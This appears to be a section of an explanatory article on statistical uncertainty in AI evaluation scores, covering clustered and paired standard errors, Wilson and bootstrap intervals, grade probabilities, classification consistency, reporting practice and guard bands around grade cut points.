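The clustered standard error is accurate only when there are many groups. Suppose six items in three pairs score 4, 4, 3, 3, 2 and 2. The ordinary standard error is 0.37 and the clustered one is 0.47. But the items in each pair got identical scores, so there are only three independent scores, 4, 3 and 2, with a standard error of 0.58.

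Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how badly intervals can fail for this reason. A small maths model answered sets of 100 problems, each a variant of a question template. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the model's score on the full pool of problems 99% of the time when each problem came from a different template, but 51% of the time when the problems came from only ten templates. Resampling whole templates to allow for the grouping raised this to 85%.

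Qiu's remedy is to estimate the correlation *ρ* between problems from the same template using earlier results on other questions, then multiply the ordinary standard error by √(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*), where *m* is the number of problems per template. The same expression gave the noise in an average of correlated sub-scores. With ten problems per template and a correlation of 0.74, the multiplier is 2.77, and the wider intervals contained the true score at least 93% of the time. When a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, the intervals contained the true score only 76% of the time with ten templates.

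### Paired differences on shared items

When two systems answer the same items, the evaluator can subtract one system's score from the other's on each item and calculate a confidence interval for the mean difference. The table shows invented composite scores for six items, averaged over several runs.

| Item | System A | System B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
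| 3 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Mean | 3.5 | 3.2 | 0.3 |

The differences have a standard deviation of 0.17, so their mean has a standard error of 0.07 and a 95% interval from 0.1 to 0.5. If the evaluator ignores the pairing, the standard error also includes the variation in difficulty that the two systems share. It rises to 0.39, and the interval widens to between −0.6 and 1.2.

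The systems' intervals, 2.8 to 4.2 and 2.5 to 3.9, mostly overlap, even though A is clearly better on items like these. Overlapping intervals are therefore weak evidence that two systems are equal. A's grade is also uncertain, because its mean score lies exactly on the cut point.

These invented scores are unusually similar. In general,

variance of the difference = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × correlation × SE_A × SE_B

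where SE_A and SE_B are the two standard errors and the correlation is between the systems' item scores. If the standard errors are equal and the correlation is 0.5, pairing halves the variance. The calculation requires either both systems' item scores or their correlation, so Miller asks developers to publish the correlation along with the paired difference and its standard error.

### Small benchmarks

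The standard errors above give valid intervals if the mean score follows a bell curve. The central limit theorem guarantees this approximately for the mean of many independent scores, but not for the mean of a few. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against relying on the theorem for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items.

They tested the intervals on simulated data, where they knew the true accuracy. They drew 100 true accuracies between 0 and 1 and, for each one, generated 200 sets of right and wrong answers at each of four benchmark sizes from 3 to 100 items. With 100 items, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. The shortfall was larger on smaller benchmarks. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, were also too narrow.

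Scores near the top or bottom of the scale cause the most obvious failures. If a system gets 20 of 20 items right, its estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%. If it gets 18 right, the interval runs from 77% to an impossible 103%.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, a formula from 1927, or a Bayesian interval. For a share *p* of *N* items correct and *z* = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

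(*p* + *z*²/(2*N*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N* + *z*²/(4*N*²))) / (1 + *z*²/*N*)

The 95% Wilson interval is 70% to 97% for 18 correct answers out of 20, and 84% to 100% for 20 out of 20. The 95% Bayesian interval for 20 out of 20, with a prior that treats every accuracy as equally likely, is 84% to 99.9%.

The simulation gave the Bayesian method an advantage, because the true accuracies were drawn from its prior. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the accuracies from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as the ordinary ones. The Wilson interval needs no prior and also performed well in the main test.

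At 100 items, the error from assuming a bell curve is small compared with the error Qiu found for problems that share a template, so an evaluator with limited time should check for related items first. The Wilson formula also applies only to items scored right or wrong. For averages of 1-to-5 scores, the t-interval is the simplest choice, but it too can have zero width, as it would if all five runs scored 3.4.

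### A bootstrap that repeats the rounding

Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average but allows it for more complicated calculations. A grade is one of these, because rounding turns a smooth range of composites into a few steps. The bootstrap treats the collected data as a stand-in for all the data the evaluator might have collected:

1. Store every sub-score with its item and run.
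2. Draw as many items as the evaluation contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Keep all the runs and sub-scores of each drawn item.
3. Average the scores exactly as in the original evaluation, then round the result to a grade.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times. The middle 95% of the composites form an interval, and the share of repetitions that earn each grade estimates that grade's probability.

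This version estimates the uncertainty for new items. If the evaluator cares only about the existing items, they keep the items fixed and draw whole runs. With five runs, there are 5⁵ = 3,125 equally likely draws, few enough to list in full. In the example, 687 of them average above 3.5, so the grade is a 4 in 22% of draws and a 3 in 78%. The middle 95% of the averages run from 3.16 to 3.64, compared with 3.0 to 3.8 for the t-interval. The bootstrap interval is too narrow because five runs rarely show the full spread of possible scores.

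An evaluator may need to draw both items and whole runs, for instance if a slow tool can affect every item in a run. The evaluator then uses the scores for the drawn items in the drawn runs. This counts some of the noise in individual answers more than once, so the interval tends to be slightly too wide.

### Why sub-scores must stay together

In each version, the sub-scores from one answer have to stay together. If the evaluator draws the accuracy score from run 1 and the honesty score from run 4, any tendency of the two to rise and fall together disappears.

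Suppose the five sub-scores in the standard example have a correlation of 0.5, and 25 runs average 3.4. The mean has a standard error of 0.12, and the chance that another 25 runs would average 3.5 or more is about 21%. Drawing each sub-score separately ignores their correlation and gives a standard error of 0.07 and a chance of 8%, which makes the grade look much more certain than it is.

Drawing the sub-scores separately can also overstate the variance of a composite. In the table of five runs, the sub-scores happened to offset one another slightly, so the variance of a single composite would rise from 0.10 to 0.16.

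### Grade probabilities and classification consistency

"The probability of a 4" can have several meanings, and they give different answers for the same five runs.

| Question | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Would one new run score a 4? | 40% (two of the five runs did) |
| Would the mean of five new runs round to 4? | 22% (bootstrap) |
| Is the expected score 3.5 or higher? | 26% (t-distribution, neutral prior) |

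An evaluator who publishes a grade probability therefore has to state what it measures. All three estimates also depend on the scores observed. If the five runs scored high by chance and averaged 3.8, the bootstrap would centre on 3.8 and make a 4 look nearly certain.

In school testing, classification consistency is the share of students who would get the same grade on two versions of a test. The equivalent for one AI system is the chance that two runs get the same grade, which is the sum of the squared grade probabilities. This chance is 52% in the standard example with independent sub-scores. Classification accuracy, which Rudner calculated for school tests, is the chance that a run gets the grade that matches the expected score. It is 60% in the same example.

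High consistency is not impressive if nearly every system gets the same grade. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement by chance) / (1 − agreement by chance)

If 90% of systems get a 3 and 10% get a 4, two sets of grades assigned at random in those proportions would agree 82% of the time. An observed agreement of 85% then gives a kappa of only 0.17.

Most students take a test once, so researchers have developed ways to estimate consistency from a single sitting. *Estimating the Consistency and Accuracy of Classifications Based on Composite Scores* (Livingston and Lewis, 1993) presents a method that calculates how many right-or-wrong items would be as precise as the actual test. It then estimates the distribution of students' true scores and calculates how often two sittings would give a student the same classification. In most of the paper's checks,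 the result was within one percentage point of the actual figure. The method could suit a leaderboard with many systems, but an evaluator with one system has no distribution of true scores to estimate.

The bootstrap described above is closer to the procedure for tests with several sections in *A Bootstrap Procedure for Estimating Decision Consistency for Single-Administration Complex Assessments* (Brennan and Wan, 2004). That procedure resamples a student's answers within each section and applies the test's own scoring rules to every resample. *Estimating Classification Consistency for Complex Assessments* (Wan, Brennan and Lee, 2007) compared it with four other methods on simulated tests and found it less accurate than the Livingston-Lewis method until it was corrected for bias. A likely reason is that each student's resamples centre on the score the student happened to get. An AI system's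 resamples centre on its observed score in the same way.

### Reporting the composite and its interval

Official guidance on AI evaluations now includes reporting a measure of uncertainty. In its July 2026 guide, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls for standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals with results. It also recommends running several trials per item and documenting how many. In the United States, NIST's January 2026 draft of voluntary practices, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, includes a section on analysing and reporting results. In its February report on statistical models, NIST adds that evaluators should disclose the assumptions behind their analysis.

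For the five runs, a report could give a composite of 3.4, a 95% interval of 3.0 to 3.8, and a grade of 3. It could add that the evaluator fixed the number of runs in advance and used the same items each time. Readers could then see how close the score is to the cut point and apply a different rounding rule, but those who wanted one grade would have to interpret several numbers.

Reporting the sub-scores alongside the composite reveals weaknesses that the average hides, but each sub-score is less certain than the composite. In the table, accuracy and completeness both average 3.4 over the five runs, with 95% margins of 0.7 and 1.4. The chance that at least one of five intervals misses its true value is also about 23% if they are independent, compared with 5% for a single interval.

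Charts should state what their error bars show. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* found that AI companies often draw error bars one standard error long, frequently without saying so. Such a bar contains the true value only about 68% of the time in large samples and about 63% with five runs, but readers tend to assume it almost certainly does. Arawjo, who wrote the paper, recommends 95% intervals instead. Readers may still treat the end of a bar as a sharp limit, so Arawjo also suggests bars that fade out towards the 99.9% interval.

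Fixing the number of runs in advance prevents an evaluator from stopping after a lucky score. The network's guide describes preregistration (agreeing on the methods before collecting data) as best practice. However, the evaluator then has to complete all the runs even if the answer seems clear after three, and has to decide beforehand which software faults justify repeating a run.

Grade probabilities show directly how secure a grade is. "Grade 3, with a 26% chance that the expected score belongs in a higher grade" is more informative than "grade 3". But readers could mistake the 26% for a forecast for the next run, and the figure depends on how it is calculated.

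### Guard bands

An evaluator who has to publish a single grade can require the score to clear the cut point by a margin, which engineers and regulators call a guard band. The standard account is *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) on deciding whether a measured product meets a specification.

Under the simplest rule, which the guide calls simple acceptance, a product passes if its measured value is within the limit. Near the limit, the chance of a wrong decision can be as high as 50%. If the acceptance limit is stricter than the real limit by two standard errors, the chance that an accepted product fails the specification is at most 2.3%, assuming a bell curve. However, the stricter limit also rejects more good products.

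The table applies this to the mean of ten runs in the standard example, using a bell curve. The standard error is 0.113, so a 4 requires a mean of at least 3.73 instead of 3.5.

| Expected score | Chance of a 4 or higher, no guard band | Chance of a 4 or higher, guard band of 0.23 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 19% | 0.2% |
| 3.5 | 50% | 2.3% |
| 3.6 | 81% | 13% |
| 3.8 | 99.6% | 74% |
| 4.0 | over 99.9% | 99% |

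The guard band nearly eliminates undeserved 4s, but it wrongly withholds the grade from a system with an expected score of 3.6 in 87% of cases. More runs reduce this error rate because they allow a narrower band. The band also creates a new boundary at 3.73, where a tiny difference can still change the grade, as Elevance's rounding rule would have moved the boundary for star ratings.

A guard band can also work in the other direction, when a wrong penalty is worse than a missed one. In one of OIML's examples, police measure speeds with a standard error of 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver has exceeded a 100 km/h limit, they have to set the ticket threshold at about 107 km/h. An evaluator who withdraws a system from use when its grade falls below 3 might want the same protection against acting on a score that was low by chance.

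If both kinds of error matter, the evaluator can set a margin on each side of the cut point and report "3 or 4" for scores within the margins. With ten runs and margins of 0.23, about 45% of the scale would have no single grade. With one run, the margins would be 0.72 and cover the whole scale. Even if that run scored exactly 3.0, the middle of its grade, the probability that the expected score belongs in that grade would be only about 84%, assuming a neutral prior.

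Guard bands do not protect against a biased judge. The OIML guide assumes that the person measuring has already corrected for every known systematic error. A bias of 0.3 would raise a system's score from 3.45 to 3.75, enough to clear the guard band and earn a 4.
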